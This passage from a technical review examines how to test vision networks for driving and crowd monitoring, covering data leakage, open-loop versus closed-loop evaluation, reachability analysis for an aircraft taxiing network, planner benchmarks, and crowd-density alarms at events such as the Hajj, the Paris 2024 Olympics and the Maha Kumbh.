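The same dependence can invalidate a test through data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the network during training. Suppose developers shuffle the frames of a video and put 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set. A test frame lacks an immediate neighbour in the training set only if both of its neighbours also went into the test set, which happens 4% of the time. The other 96% have a nearly identical training image taken a twentieth of a second earlier or later. A program that simply copied the angle from the most similar training image would score extremely well on this test but be useless on a new road.

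DeepTest's retraining experiment probably has this problem. DeepTest added fog and rain to frames from a single Udacity recording, trained Epoch on a random 66% of the altered frames and tested it on the remaining 34%. Epoch's MSE fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. But with a random split of this size, about 88% of the test frames have an immediate neighbour in the training set, so some of the improvement may come from training on the same stretch of road.

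Splitting a video into longer chunks leaves fewer near-duplicates, but each chunk still shares its road, light and weather with the chunks around it. Eraqi and colleagues criticised an earlier team for testing on random chunks from every video in the dataset. They said this makes predicting the steering much easier, but didn't measure how much. For their own test, they held out two of the 11 videos completely, so that the places, times of day and driving conditions differed from those in training. Udacity also supplies its test clip as a separate recording, according to Ul Haq and colleagues.

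Holding out whole drives isn't enough if two drives follow the same route, because the network can still learn the road. Developers who want to know how it will perform elsewhere have to hold out whole places as well. Crowd photographs carry a similar risk. UCF-QNRF's split by crowd size, for example, doesn't prevent two photographs of the same gathering from being split between the training and test sets.

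Developers can check for leakage with a program that copies the label of the most similar training image. If its error is much lower on a random split than on held-out drives or cameras, the random split is leaking, and any network's score on it is probably too good.

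## From steering error to driving failure

Testing on whole drives and places held out of training shows how well a network predicts a human driver's steering on new roads. It doesn't show how the network would drive there, because the human driver decided where the camera went. Researchers call this kind of test on recorded images open-loop evaluation. In closed-loop evaluation, the network steers a real or simulated car, so each prediction affects the next image. When the network turns the car, the camera turns too, and the next image shows the road from the new angle (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*).

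### Equal errors, different paths

Suppose that a car is driving along a straight road at 72 km/h. If the steering error varies over time, the car moves sideways by about

y(t) ≈ (v² / L) ∫₀ᵗ (t − s) · δ(s) ds

where v is the speed, L is the wheelbase and δ(s) is the error at the road wheels at time s, in radians. For a constant error, this reduces to the drift formula derived earlier. The factor (t − s) gives early errors more weight, because the car keeps moving in the wrong direction after the error itself has ended.

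With a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and 20 predictions a second, four sequences of errors have these effects:

| Error at the road wheels | MAE | Average signed error | Sideways movement after 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° to the left in every frame | 1° | 1° left | 1.29 m |
| 1° left for half a second, then 1° right | 1° | 0° | 0.65 m |
| 1° left and 1° right in alternate frames | 1° | 0° | 0.06 m |
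| 5° left and 5° right in alternate frames | 5° | 0° | 0.32 m |

The steady error and the alternating 1-degree error have the same MAE and RMSE, but the steady error moves the car 20 times as far. The alternating 5-degree error has five times the MAE of the steady one but moves the car only a quarter as far. The average signed error doesn't determine how far the car moves either. It is zero for an error that switches sides once, but that error moves the car ten times as far as one that switches in every frame.

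### After the first mistake

The formula takes the errors as given, but a network also responds to the new view once the car has drifted. Suppose a network has a constant bias of 0.2 degrees to the left and steers back by 0.5 degrees for every metre the car is off centre. The car settles 0.4 metres to the left, where the correction cancels the bias. A second network with the same bias steers back by only 0.1 degrees per metre, so its car settles 2 metres to the left, outside the lane. On images recorded from the centre of the lane, both networks have the same error of 0.2 degrees.

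The response can be weak because careful drivers record few views from off centre. In the worst case, one mistake in the car leads to views that the network can't handle at all, so every later frame also goes wrong. If such a network makes a serious mistake on one recorded frame in 1,000, it would average 0.2 bad frames in ten seconds of recording (200 frames) but about 19 in ten seconds of driving. For a small error rate ε and T frames, the number of bad frames grows roughly as εT on the recording and εT²/2 in the car. Real networks usually recover from some mistakes, so their totals fall somewhere between the two.

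### Forty-five networks in a simulated town

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how well open-loop error predicts driving performance. They trained 45 networks, each on between 0.2 and 80 hours of driving by an automated expert in CARLA, an urban driving simulator. The expert had access to the exact position of every car and pedestrian. The networks also differed in settings such as depth, loss function and the cameras used in training. Each network received an image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "left", and predicted only the steering angle. The expert's rules controlled the throttle and brakes.

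Training took place in one town, and the main test in another town with different weather. In each evaluation, a network attempted 25 trips to a destination past moving obstacles, and the success rate was the share of trips it completed. The team evaluated the networks at several stages of training and kept the half with the lowest open-loop error. The table shows the correlation between open-loop error and success rate, ignoring its sign:

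| Open-loop measure | Recorded images | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Forward camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error | Forward camera, with disturbed steering | 0.54 |
| Squared error | Three cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error | Forward camera | 0.61 |
| Left, straight or right | Forward camera | 0.65 |
| Relative error above a limit | Forward camera | 0.64 |

The "left, straight or right" measure sorts the predicted and true angles into those three groups and counts the mismatches. The last measure counts the frames in which the error exceeds a set fraction of the true angle.

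Squared error accounts for 15% of the variation in success when measured on the forward camera and 59% with three cameras, based on the squares of the correlations. The two extra cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resemble the view from a car that has turned off course. The disturbed recordings show the expert recovering after the simulator pushed its steering to one side. Both additions test how a network responds away from the expert's path, where the two biased networks above would differ.

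Weighting errors by speed, or adding up signed errors over successive frames, did not raise the correlation. This surprised the team, because the sum should expose a steady bias. A likely reason is that the images still come from the expert's path, so the sum can't show how a network would respond to its own drift.

Two of the networks had similar open-loop errors but drove very differently. One crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. The first was trained with squared error on the forward camera, and the second with absolute error on three cameras.

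Codevilla and colleagues also tested whether a developer could use open-loop error to choose the best setting, such as the depth of the network. In 12 such choices, the lowest squared error identified the network that drove best six times, and the lowest relative error did so ten times. Some of the networks drove almost equally well. In the training town, for example, a deep network completed 19 trips (76%) and a shallow one 17 (68%). Relative error is also useful only for ranking networks. With the limit set at 10% of the true angle, even the best networks in these comparisons exceeded it on about 89% of frames.

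The ranking of the measures is less certain than the general finding. Some of the data points aren't independent because they are the same network at different stages of training. The team also selected the better half separately for each measure, so the correlations come from different sets of networks. The gap between 0.39 and 0.77 is large enough to matter, but the gap between 0.61 and 0.65 probably isn't.

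Closed-loop measures can also conflict. The average share of the route completed correlated at only 0.44 with the distance driven between infractions, such as collisions or driving on the pavement. A network that stops early may avoid infractions while completing little of the route, so a closed-loop test needs more than one measure.

### Violations without large errors

Ul Haq and colleagues (2021) counted the dangerous drives that an open-loop test would miss, which a correlation doesn't show. They tested three networks from the Udacity challenge with PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. The whole study covered more than 700 scenarios and took about 350 hours of simulation. To compare open-loop with closed-loop testing, they used 90 of these scenarios for each network, chosen so that every pair of values of the 32 scenario settings, such as curved road and snow, occurred at least once.

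As described earlier, the pass limits were an MAE below 2.5 degrees in the open-loop test and a distance of less than about 1 metre from the lane centre in the closed-loop test. The team recorded any distance above 1.5 metres as 1.5.

| Network | Passed both | Passed open loop only | Passed closed loop only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
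| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The networks caused 224 violations in 270 simulated drives, and 150 of them (67%) occurred in scenarios that the network had passed in the open-loop test. In one such scenario, the error was below 1 degree in every frame, but the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre. This fits the drift formula, where a constant 1-degree error at the road wheels moves a car 1.5 metres in 2.6 seconds at 30 km/h.

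Large open-loop errors were a much more reliable sign. Of the 76 scenarios that had them, 74 ended in a violation. The team's statement that large errors always led to violations is slightly too strong, although both exceptions were close to the limits and happened on short roads, where the car had little time to drift. The 97% violation rate is also less impressive given that 83% of all drives ended in a violation, as did 77% of the scenarios that a network passed in the open-loop test.

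The rank correlation between open-loop error and distance from the lane centre was below 0.5 for all three networks. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the scenarios in the same order. Recording every large departure as 1.5 metres removed the differences between the worst drives, which may have affected the correlations.

Some of the disagreement comes from the open-loop limit of 2.5 degrees, which is about four times the tolerance derived earlier for a constant error at 30 km/h. A stricter limit would catch more of the violations. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the limit changes the counts but not the conclusion that open-loop testing is too optimistic.

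### The search for a shortcut

Each simulation took up to 20 or 30 minutes, so it would help to know when the faster open-loop test is enough. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions under which it is. They first used a random forest to find the settings most closely linked to agreement between the tests. They then ran more scenarios that combined these settings and used a rule-learning program to turn the results into rules based on conditions such as "the road is curved". Finally, they ran further scenarios for each rule until they knew its accuracy to within about 10 percentage points.

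The best rule for predicting agreement between the tests applied to Chauffeur on straight roads beside pavement, and it was right 71% of the time. Before the final step, its accuracy had appeared to be 90%, but that estimate came from only a few scenarios. For Komanda, the best rule covered rainy scenes without buildings and was right only 59% of the time. The most accurate rule overall predicted disagreement for Autumn on curved roads, where the tests gave different results in 95% of scenarios. Developers therefore couldn't safely skip the simulator under any condition the team found.

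A 2023 study by Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella was more favourable to open-loop testing. It repeated the comparison with several assumptions changed and added a physical radio-controlled car. Open-loop failures matched closed-loop ones, both in simulation and on the physical car, when the team looked at the place just before a failure and used similar-looking images with accurate labels. A plausible explanation is that averaging over a whole scenario dilutes a few bad predictions at a critical point. However, developers usually learn where that point is only after the car has failed there.

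These studies support using open-loop tests to reject poor networks with little effort, but passing such tests isn't enough to approve a network. Ul Haq and colleagues add that an open-loop test may be sufficient if the network only warns a human driver, because its predictions then don't change where the car goes.

### Which starting positions end off the runway

Reachability analysis works out all the starting positions from which a system will fail within a set time, whereas a simulator normally tests one starting position at a time. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) applies it to TaxiNet, an image regressor that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a runway. TaxiNet uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and the angle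 between its heading and the centreline in degrees. A simple controller converts the two estimates into a rate of turn.

The test aircraft is a simulated Cessna moving at 5 metres per second. On one runway, it fails if it gets 10 metres or more from the centreline. The margin at position p is therefore

l = 10 − |p|

and the value of a starting state x is the smallest margin along the path that follows:

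V(x, t) = min l(x(τ)), for all times τ from t to T

If V is zero or negative, the aircraft leaves the runway before time T. An aircraft 8 metres from the centreline and pointing 10 degrees outward has a margin of 2 metres, for example, and reaches the edge after about 2.3 seconds unless the controller turns it back. The smallest margin from now on is either the margin now or the smallest margin from the next moment on:

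V(x, t) ≈ min{ l(x), V(x′, t + Δt) }

Here x′ is the state a short time Δt later. Working backwards from T with this rule gives the value of every state without simulating each path separately. The method needs to know how the aircraft will steer in each state, and no formula predicts what TaxiNet will do with an image. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore proceeded as follows:

1. They sampled about a million combinations of position, heading, time of day and cloud cover.
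2. The X-Plane flight simulator rendered the camera image for each one, and TaxiNet and the controller produced a steering command.
3. They trained another network, using a method called DeepReach, to learn V from these commands over a period of ten seconds.
4. They marked every starting state with a value of zero or less as failing.

The analysis took about 15 hours. Simulating a full path from each of the million states would have taken an estimated 70 days.

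In many of the starting states that led to failure, the aircraft was close to the runway's edge and pointing outward, as one would expect. Other failures had causes that would be hard to guess. From one starting state, the aircraft left the runway in the morning because TaxiNet treated a side marking as the centreline, but it stayed on the runway at night, when the marking was too dark to cause this error. From another, the aircraft left the runway only at night, when the centreline was hard to make out.

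### Why a large error may be harmless

The team also marked every starting image on which TaxiNet's error exceeded a limit, and compared these images with the failing states. The two sets differed because the aircraft recovered after some large initial errors and left the runway after some small ones. Raising or lowering the limit didn't make the sets match.

The first image determines only one of many steering commands, so an aircraft in the middle of the runway has time to recover from a bad first estimate. A wrong estimate may even help. If the aircraft is 3 metres left of the centreline and TaxiNet estimates 6, the controller still turns it right, only more sharply. But a small error can turn the aircraft towards a misleading marking that isn't yet in view.

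Uncertainty estimates had similar problems. The five TaxiNets in an ensemble gave similar but wrong estimates in some failing states and different estimates in some safe ones. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise images from the failing states, and it flagged 98% of them on average in evening scenes that it had not trained on. When they used conformal prediction to aim for 99.5%, the average rose to 99.2%, but the share of all images classified correctly fell from 94% to 90%. On an unfamiliar runway at San Francisco, that share was about 71%.

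When the classifier flagged an image, the aircraft slowed slightly and could eventually stop. With this fallback, the share of starting states that ended off the runway fell from 25.8% to 14.8%. The aircraft was simulated with simplified motion, and a network produced the map of failing states, so the result isn't a proof of safety. A car in traffic would be much harder to analyse, because the state would also include the position and speed of every nearby vehicle.

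### When a simple rule drives better

Path planners for cars show the same conflict between the two kinds of test on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The planners receive a map and the true positions of other road users instead of images, so any failure comes from planning rather than perception.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested planners on 1,118 scenarios. The open-loop score measures how closely a planned path matches the human driver's over eight seconds. The closed-loop scores come from 15-second simulations and cover collisions, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. Other vehicles repeat their recorded movements in one version of the simulation and react to the car in the second.

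The simplest planner is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule from 2000 for following the car ahead:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)ⁿ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the current speed, v₀ the target speed, s the distance to the car ahead and s* the desired distance. The constants a and n control how quickly the car accelerates. On an empty road the last term is zero, and the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. When the gap shrinks to s*, the last term equals one and the car brakes. For steering, the planner follows the centre of the lane.

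| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules and learned | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Human driver's path | Recorded | 100 | 94 | 80 |

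All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. PDM-Open, a small network that receives only the lane centre and the car's own recent motion, had the highest open-loop score of any planner and one of the lowest closed-loop scores. In one scenario, it correctly predicted the human driver's lane, but small errors built up and it drove off the road. In the same scenario, IDM stayed safely on the road but had a lower open-loop score because it chose a different lane from the human.

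PDM-Closed improves on IDM by comparing 15 plans at a time, one for each combination of five target speeds and three positions across the lane. It simulates each plan for four seconds, assuming that other road users keep their current velocity, and picks the one that scores best on safety, progress and comfort. If that plan still leads to a simulated collision within two seconds, PDM-Closed brakes hard.

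PDM-Hybrid provides the clearest evidence against judging planners by their open-loop score. It uses a network to adjust PDM-Closed's path, but only the part more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator's controller never uses. The two planners therefore drive identically, yet the adjustment doubles the open-loop score from 42 to 84. When Dauner and colleagues let the network adjust the whole path, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the closed-loop score in reactive traffic dropped to 58.

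Two features of the benchmark may favour the rule-based planners. PDM-Closed chooses its plans with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's scoring. The reactive traffic follows IDM. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which found the same reversal, warns that this may give the IDM planner an unfair advantage. But IDM also beat every learned planner in recorded traffic, where the other vehicles don't follow its rule, so assumptions shared with the benchmark can't explain the whole result.

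All the learned planners in the comparison were trained to imitate recorded drivers, so the results don't show that learning itself is the problem. *DriveMLP*, which learned by trial and error, scored close to PDM-Closed, although the two papers may not have used the same scenarios.

### Between a recording and a full simulation

NAVSIM, a newer benchmark for planners that use camera images, is a compromise between the two kinds of evaluation. In its original form, the planner receives recorded images once and commits to a path, which the short simulation described earlier scores. This penalises a plan that leads to a collision, even if the plan is close to the human driver's. But the planner never receives images from positions its own mistakes would lead to, so the test can't show whether it would recover.

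Bench2Drive runs fully closed-loop in CARLA, where the planner keeps receiving new images as it drives. This difference affected the results of the experiments by Löwens and colleagues described earlier, in which stored features from past drives could nearly replace current images on NAVSIM but not on Bench2Drive. A high NAVSIM score is therefore good evidence of sensible short-term plans, but weaker evidence that a planner can drive for minutes at a time.

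The top NAVSIM scores are also close to the human driver's, so the benchmark has little room left to distinguish the best planners. Bench2Drive is more informative about recovery, but its images are computer-generated rather than real.

### How far to trust a simulator

A simulated failure may come from the images rather than the driving. To measure this, Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated drives with stretches of the Udacity test video that required similar steering, and compared each network's MAE on the two:

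| Network | Average difference between simulated and real images | MAE on the whole real test video |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 0.7° | 0.9° |
| Komanda | 0.6° | 1.0° |
| Chauffeur | 2.0° | 1.4° |

They concluded that simulated images are a reliable alternative to real ones because the average differences were below 2.5 degrees. That limit is generous because it is larger than any of the networks' usual errors. For Chauffeur, switching from real to simulated images made a bigger difference than its average error on real video. When the results for a pair were inconsistent, Chauffeur always did worse on the simulated images, so some of its simulated violations might not occur on a real road. The comparison between open-loop and closed-loop tests is less affected because both used simulated images.

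One remedy is to make the simulator's images look more realistic. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella used a neural network to translate them, and the steering predictions then came close to those on real images. But translation can't add situations that the simulator leaves out. Baresi and colleagues generated new scenes because the driving conditions available in a simulator limit what it can test.

Simulated traffic can also be unrealistic. In nuPlan's recorded version, other vehicles are too aggressive because they ignore the car being tested and may drive into it. Objects can also suddenly appear in front of the car if it travels faster than the human driver did. In the reactive version, other vehicles are too passive and keep strictly to the centre of their lanes. The human driver's path scores 94 in recorded traffic but 80 in reactive traffic, probably because the reactive vehicles no longer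 leave the gaps that the driver used. Doing well in both versions is therefore stronger evidence that a planner works than doing well in just one.

There is much less evidence from physical vehicles. Codevilla and colleagues worked almost entirely in simulation and weren't sure that their detailed correlations would hold on real roads. NVIDIA's 2016 car steered itself on real roads, but a human driver was ready to take over, and the results don't show which open-loop errors would have caused a crash. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella used a radio-controlled car, which adds a real camera and real mechanical delays but can't reproduce how a full-size car behaves at motorway speed, where the steering tolerance is far smaller.

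Developers can check a simulator by driving the same bends in it and on a closed track, with the same network and at the same speed. If the car settles 10 centimetres from the lane centre in the simulator but 40 centimetres on the track, the simulator understates the error. The cause could be how it simulates the images, the delay between camera and steering, or the tyres. To help narrow this down, developers can run the network on the track video afterwards. If its predictions match those on the simulated images, the fault probably lies in how the simulator models the car.

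## Crowd density estimates at real events

The evidence on crowd counters comes from recordings of past disasters and from systems that ran at real events, because nobody can pack people together until they are in danger just to test a counter.

### What a safety officer needs to know

A crowd can be dangerously tight in one spot and comfortable everywhere else. Suppose 400 people stand in an enclosure of 200 square metres, an average of 2 per square metre. If 140 of them are pressed against a barrier in 20 square metres, the density there is 7 per square metre, while the density in the rest of the enclosure is about 1.4. A counter that reports exactly 400 has no error, but a safety officer who sees only this total has no reason to act.

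The officer also needs to know how quickly the density is rising. If one more person enters those 20 square metres each second than leaves, the density rises from a busy 3 people per square metre to a dangerous 6 in one minute. The officer also needs to know which way people are moving to decide which entrance to close. A density map of a single photograph shows neither the rate nor the direction, so the system has to compare successive frames.

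Some researchers try to forecast future density maps from earlier ones. Fujii, Hachiuma and Saito (2024), in *CrowdMAC*, note that these forecasts depend heavily on the earlier maps, which often miss people. They hid parts of the maps during training to help their network cope better with these gaps.

### How dense is too dense

The figure of 7 people per square metre comes from John Fruin, an engineer who studied pedestrian crowds. He wrote that at about this density a crowd becomes "almost a fluid mass". *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* (2012) quotes him in its analysis of the Love Parade, a music festival in Duisburg, Germany, where people suffocated in a crush in 2010. The paper adds that density alone often does not cause the deaths. Bodies in constant contact pass forces to one another, and people can no longer control where they go.

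*The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters*, by Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen, analyses video of the crush during the Hajj on 12 January 2006, at the entrance to the Jamarat Bridge in Mina, near Mecca. Software with a reported accuracy of about 95% tracked people's positions and speeds in an area of 20 by 14 metres for 45 minutes.

Once the local density passed 6 people per square metre, the flow fell to a third or less of its earlier value. Fewer people then left the area than entered it, which compressed the crowd further. At 11:53 the smooth flow broke up into stop-and-go waves. The waves were visible for 26 minutes before the crowd began to throw people about in all directions at 12:19, a state the team calls crowd turbulence. Some people stumbled, and those behind them couldn't stop.

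Helbing and colleagues propose a different warning measure, which they call pressure:

pressure = density × variance of the velocity

Turbulence began when the crowd pressure passed 0.02 per second squared, and the accident began when the pressure peaked. At the same place a year earlier, the pressure stayed lower and nobody was crushed. Two years at one site are weak evidence for a universal limit, but they suggest that a monitor should measure movement as well as density.

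Many models assume that a crowd stops moving at some maximum density, but Johansson and Helbing (2008), in *From Crowd Dynamics to Crowd Safety*, found people still moving at local densities of 10 per square metre. Body size may explain part of the difference, so a limit measured in one country may be wrong for another. The densities from Mina fit an older standard curve when multiplied by 0.7, so 10 people per square metre there would correspond to about 7 on that curve.

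The size of the area over which researchers measure density matters at least as much. Helbing's team calculated the local density at a point as

ρ = Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ² / R²) / (πR²)

where dⱼ is the distance to person j and R sets how far the measurement reaches. They used an R of 1 metre. If the tight patch in the example above is a circle, the formula gives these densities at its centre:

| R | Measured density |
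|---|---|
| 1 metre | 7.0 per square metre |
| 3 metres | 4.3 per square metre |
| 5 metres | 2.7 per square metre |

An alarm set at 5 would go off for this crowd with the smallest R but not with the other two. In Mina, the highest local densities were about twice the average, so an average of 3 could hide a local density of 6.

### From people per pixel to people per square metre

To convert a density map, a system needs to know how much ground each pixel covers. Liu, Lis and colleagues (2018), in *Geometric and Physical Constraints for Drone-Based Head Plane Crowd Density Estimation*, calculate this from the camera's position and angle. These determine a homography, a formula that converts each pixel (x, y) into a position (x′, y′) on a flat plane. They place the plane at average head height, because heads are what the camera sees in a crowd. The area that one pixel covers is then

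M = |∂x′/∂x · ∂y′/∂y − ∂x′/∂y · ∂y′/∂x|

and the density in people per square metre is the density map's value divided by M.

For a camera that points at the horizon from h metres above the heads, with a focal length of f pixels, the formula reduces to

M = d³ / (f² · h)

where d is the distance along the ground. With an f of 1,000 pixels and an h of 8 metres, the same value on the density map means very different things:

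| Distance | Area per pixel | Meaning of 0.004 people per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 20 metres | 0.001 m² | 4 per square metre |
| 40 metres | 0.008 m² | 0.5 per square metre |

The value of a single pixel also depends on how widely the developers blurred each head, so it is safer to add up the people in a patch of a few square metres and divide by its area.

Small geometric errors can make a dangerously dense crowd appear less dense. If engineers project the heads onto the ground, 9.7 metres below this camera, instead of onto the head plane, they overestimate the area by 47%, and a true density of 7 people per square metre appears as 4.8. If the camera tilts by about half a degree, the image shifts by roughly 10 pixels and the density estimate at 40 metres is wrong by around 15%. Slopes and steps add further errors because the method assumes a flat surface unless developers supply a terrain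 model.

Researchers have had little data for testing this conversion. *Counting People by Estimating People Flows* (2020) identifies only one public single-camera video dataset with an accurate camera position, which shows a square in Venice. Liu and colleagues used the same footage and filmed a university campus from a drone, but their campus images contain at most 301 people. Neither test shows how well the conversion works in a crush.

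### France's trial at the 2024 Olympics

France has published an official evaluation of crowd software at real events. A May 2023 law allowed police and transport operators to run algorithms on live camera images at large events, and required a committee to assess the results. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) covers the Paris police, the Paris transport operator RATP, the national railway SNCF and the town of Cannes.

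The committee judged the software broadly satisfactory at detecting high density, intrusions and people going the wrong way. It was uneven for abandoned objects and very poor for fires and people who had fallen. The table shows RATP's figures for the Olympics and the police's for the Paralympics:

| Operator and task | Alerts | False alerts | Share false | Useful in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
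| RATP, density | 346 | 41 | 12% | 1 |
| RATP, intrusion | 1,546 | 324 | 21% | 11 |
| RATP, abandoned objects | 193 | 151 | 78% | 2 |
| Police, density | 401 | 42 | 10% | – |

Measuring crowd density is probably easier than detecting abandoned bags or falls because the software only has to estimate how many people are in a marked area. To recognise an abandoned bag, it also has to work out whether the owner is nearby, and it often mistook station furniture and puddles for luggage. It couldn't tell people who had collapsed from people who had sat down.

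The low share of false density alerts is weaker evidence than it looks. Operators often set the alarm threshold high, for example at more than ten people standing at over 5 per square metre, so that the alarm would rarely go off. At the Cannes film festival, the software produced no density alerts. More importantly, the operators rarely measured how many dangerous crowds the software missed, because somebody would have had to watch all the video. After crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, SNCF checked whether the software should have raised an alarm, and found that none of the cameras set up for density could have captured the problem.

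The committee also reports that the software sometimes counted tightly packed people poorly, which is when an accurate density estimate matters most. In the police tests, the cause was the height of the cameras. The software also did badly when cameras were too close to the crowd, because the images didn't show whole bodies. Results were better in corridors than in open spaces, and worse at night and in heavy rain.

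The Comité d'évaluation found the results for sudden crowd movements too uncertain to judge. RATP had set the speed threshold for alerts so high that it received none during the Olympics, and SNCF recorded only two over its whole trial. The few responses suggest that the software could confuse people walking calmly in the same direction with a crowd surge. This is a serious gap because movement gave the earliest warning in Mina.

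No density alert led anyone to send a team. The committee attributes this to dense crowds forming at exits and ticket gates, where staff were already present in exceptional numbers and would have reacted anyway. The trial therefore can't show what the software would add at an event with too few staff. The operators supplied the statistics and each chose their own criteria, although committee members visited several sites.

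The trial was due to end in March 2025, but a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics moved the end date to 31 December 2027. *Amendement N° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) would have ended the trial a year earlier, but it failed in December 2025. Another amendment in the Assemblée nationale proposed extending the trial to the end of 2030.

### The crush at the Maha Kumbh

On 29 January 2025, a crowd crush killed pilgrims at the Maha Kumbh, a six-week Hindu festival in Prayagraj, India, where the authorities were using AI to monitor crowds. The official death toll was 30. Working With Crowds' *Crowd Safety Analysis* cites a news investigation that found at least 79 deaths.

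Accounts roughly agree on the system's size. DW reported more than 2,700 cameras, more than 300 of them with AI, while The Tribune's *AI based surveillance to boost safety of pilgrims at Maha Kumbh* put the number with AI at about 250. If the AI cameras were spread evenly over the site's 4,000 hectares, there would be one for every 13 to 16 hectares, though the authorities presumably concentrated them at busy points.

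Before the crush, police explained their method to Gulf News for *India uses AI to stop stampedes at Kumbh Mela*. The software counted heads or torsos where whole bodies weren't visible. It measured flow and density at the entrances, and police added these up and interpolated to estimate the whole crowd. They checked the estimate against rail and bus data. This is a sensible way to estimate a total, but interpolation can't reveal a tight spot between measured locations. The system had a separate alarm for sections of the crowd that became too concentrated.

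It has not been established whether that alarm worked on the night. A senior official said in Context's *Did AI fail to prevent fatal stampede at India's Kumbh festival?* (2025) that the cameras sent timely alerts "from every junction", but that too few police were there to stop a jam from forming. A police official described a second crush across the river, where forces were limited. Both spoke anonymously, and both had an interest in how the public saw the response. The head of the control centre said only that the police would work out after the festival where the AI had been right and wrong.

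NPR (2025) reported about 50,000 security personnel in the city. This doesn't contradict the official, because a large force can still leave too few officers where a crush begins. According to Working With Crowds, people had also broken through barricades to reach the bathing site, and a density estimate alone could not have prevented that.

An investigator would need the log of alerts, the estimated density at the site of the crush, the video to check that estimate against, and a record of who received each alert and how they responded. The official's account includes none of these, so the evidence doesn't show whether the estimator failed or succeeded. After the crush, festival authorities told The Tribune that the AI cameras had given them real-time insight into density per square metre and the flow of people, but their description doesn't establish how accurate the system was.

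### Gate counts, ticket limits, phones and observers

Simpler methods can supply some of the same information. Turnstiles measure the flow through each entrance directly, and subtracting exits from entries gives the number inside, but small errors build up. If 20,000 people enter and 15,000 leave, but the entry counters miss 1% of arrivals, the count is 4,800 instead of 5,000, a 4% error. Gate counts also can't show where people stand inside.

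Ticket limits have the same weakness. A limit of 400 people would allow the crowd in the earlier example, including the 140 at the barrier. Limits prevent a venue from becoming too full overall, but they don't control people without tickets who gather outside, and they don't suit an open festival like the Maha Kumbh.

Phone data can show large movements across a city, such as a crowd leaving a stadium for one station. But a mobile operator sees only its own customers and has to estimate the whole crowd from them, and phone-mast locations are usually too coarse to pick out a tightly packed area of 20 square metres. Phone data is therefore better suited to deciding where to send stewards than to warning of a crush in progress.

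Trained observers can notice things that a density map leaves out, such as people calling for help or climbing barriers. But they can miss changes in how a crowd moves. Helbing's team discovered the transition to stop-and-go waves only when they replayed their video at ten times normal speed. A control room could speed up the last few minutes of video from each camera in the same way, without AI.

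These methods work best together because gate counts measure the inflow, cameras show where people gather, and on-site staff can confirm what is happening.

### From an alarm to a closed entrance

An alarm has to come early enough for someone to act. If the density must stay below a limit D, is rising at a rate r, and takes a time T to stop rising after the alarm, the alarm has to sound at

alarm level = D − r · T

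In the earlier example, r is 3 people per square metre per minute. With D at 6 and a delay of one minute, the alarm has to sound at a density of 3. With a delay of two minutes, the alarm level is zero, so no density alarm at the barrier can be early enough, and the venue has to watch the flow towards the barrier instead. An alarm set at 5, as in France, would leave 20 seconds before the density reaches D. If the counter misses a fifth of the people in a dense crowd, that alarm sounds only when the true density is 6.25, which is above D.

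Lowering the alarm level gives officers more time to respond but causes more false alarms. At the Cannes festival, the software raised 37,194 alarms of all kinds, with one officer on duty per shift. The officers dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to intervene in person. Cannes later chose better camera positions and raised its alarm levels, which made the workload manageable but made the software more likely to miss something.

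Only one of RATP's 305 correct density alerts mattered in practice. To avoid repeated alerts, RATP required at least 30 seconds between alerts of the same type from the same camera, which is long enough for the density in the example to rise by another 1.5.

Newer systems have less developed alarms than counting methods. In 2026, AllGhayth and colleagues tested a drone alarm that caught only one of two dangerous episodes, although they report in their summary that it responded to real congestion in two of six clips. In the clip where it worked, 77% of the frames it flagged were not dangerous. They now recommend using it only to direct an operator's attention.

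They also argue that crowd disasters are failures of monitoring first and of crowd control second. The October 2022 disaster in Seoul's Itaewon district, which killed 159 people, is a counterexample, because callers began warning the police of a possible crush almost four hours beforehand. Seoul has since introduced cameras that estimate crowd density, but installing them is not evidence that they detect danger reliably or that anyone will respond faster.

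In France, the law treats the software as an aid, so a trained operator has to check each alert before anyone acts on it. In Cannes, only municipal police officers could use the software, so staffing the screens left fewer officers on the street. SNCF didn't use it in stations where nobody could arrive in time. RATP, which had teams nearby, halved the time from an alert to an intervention.

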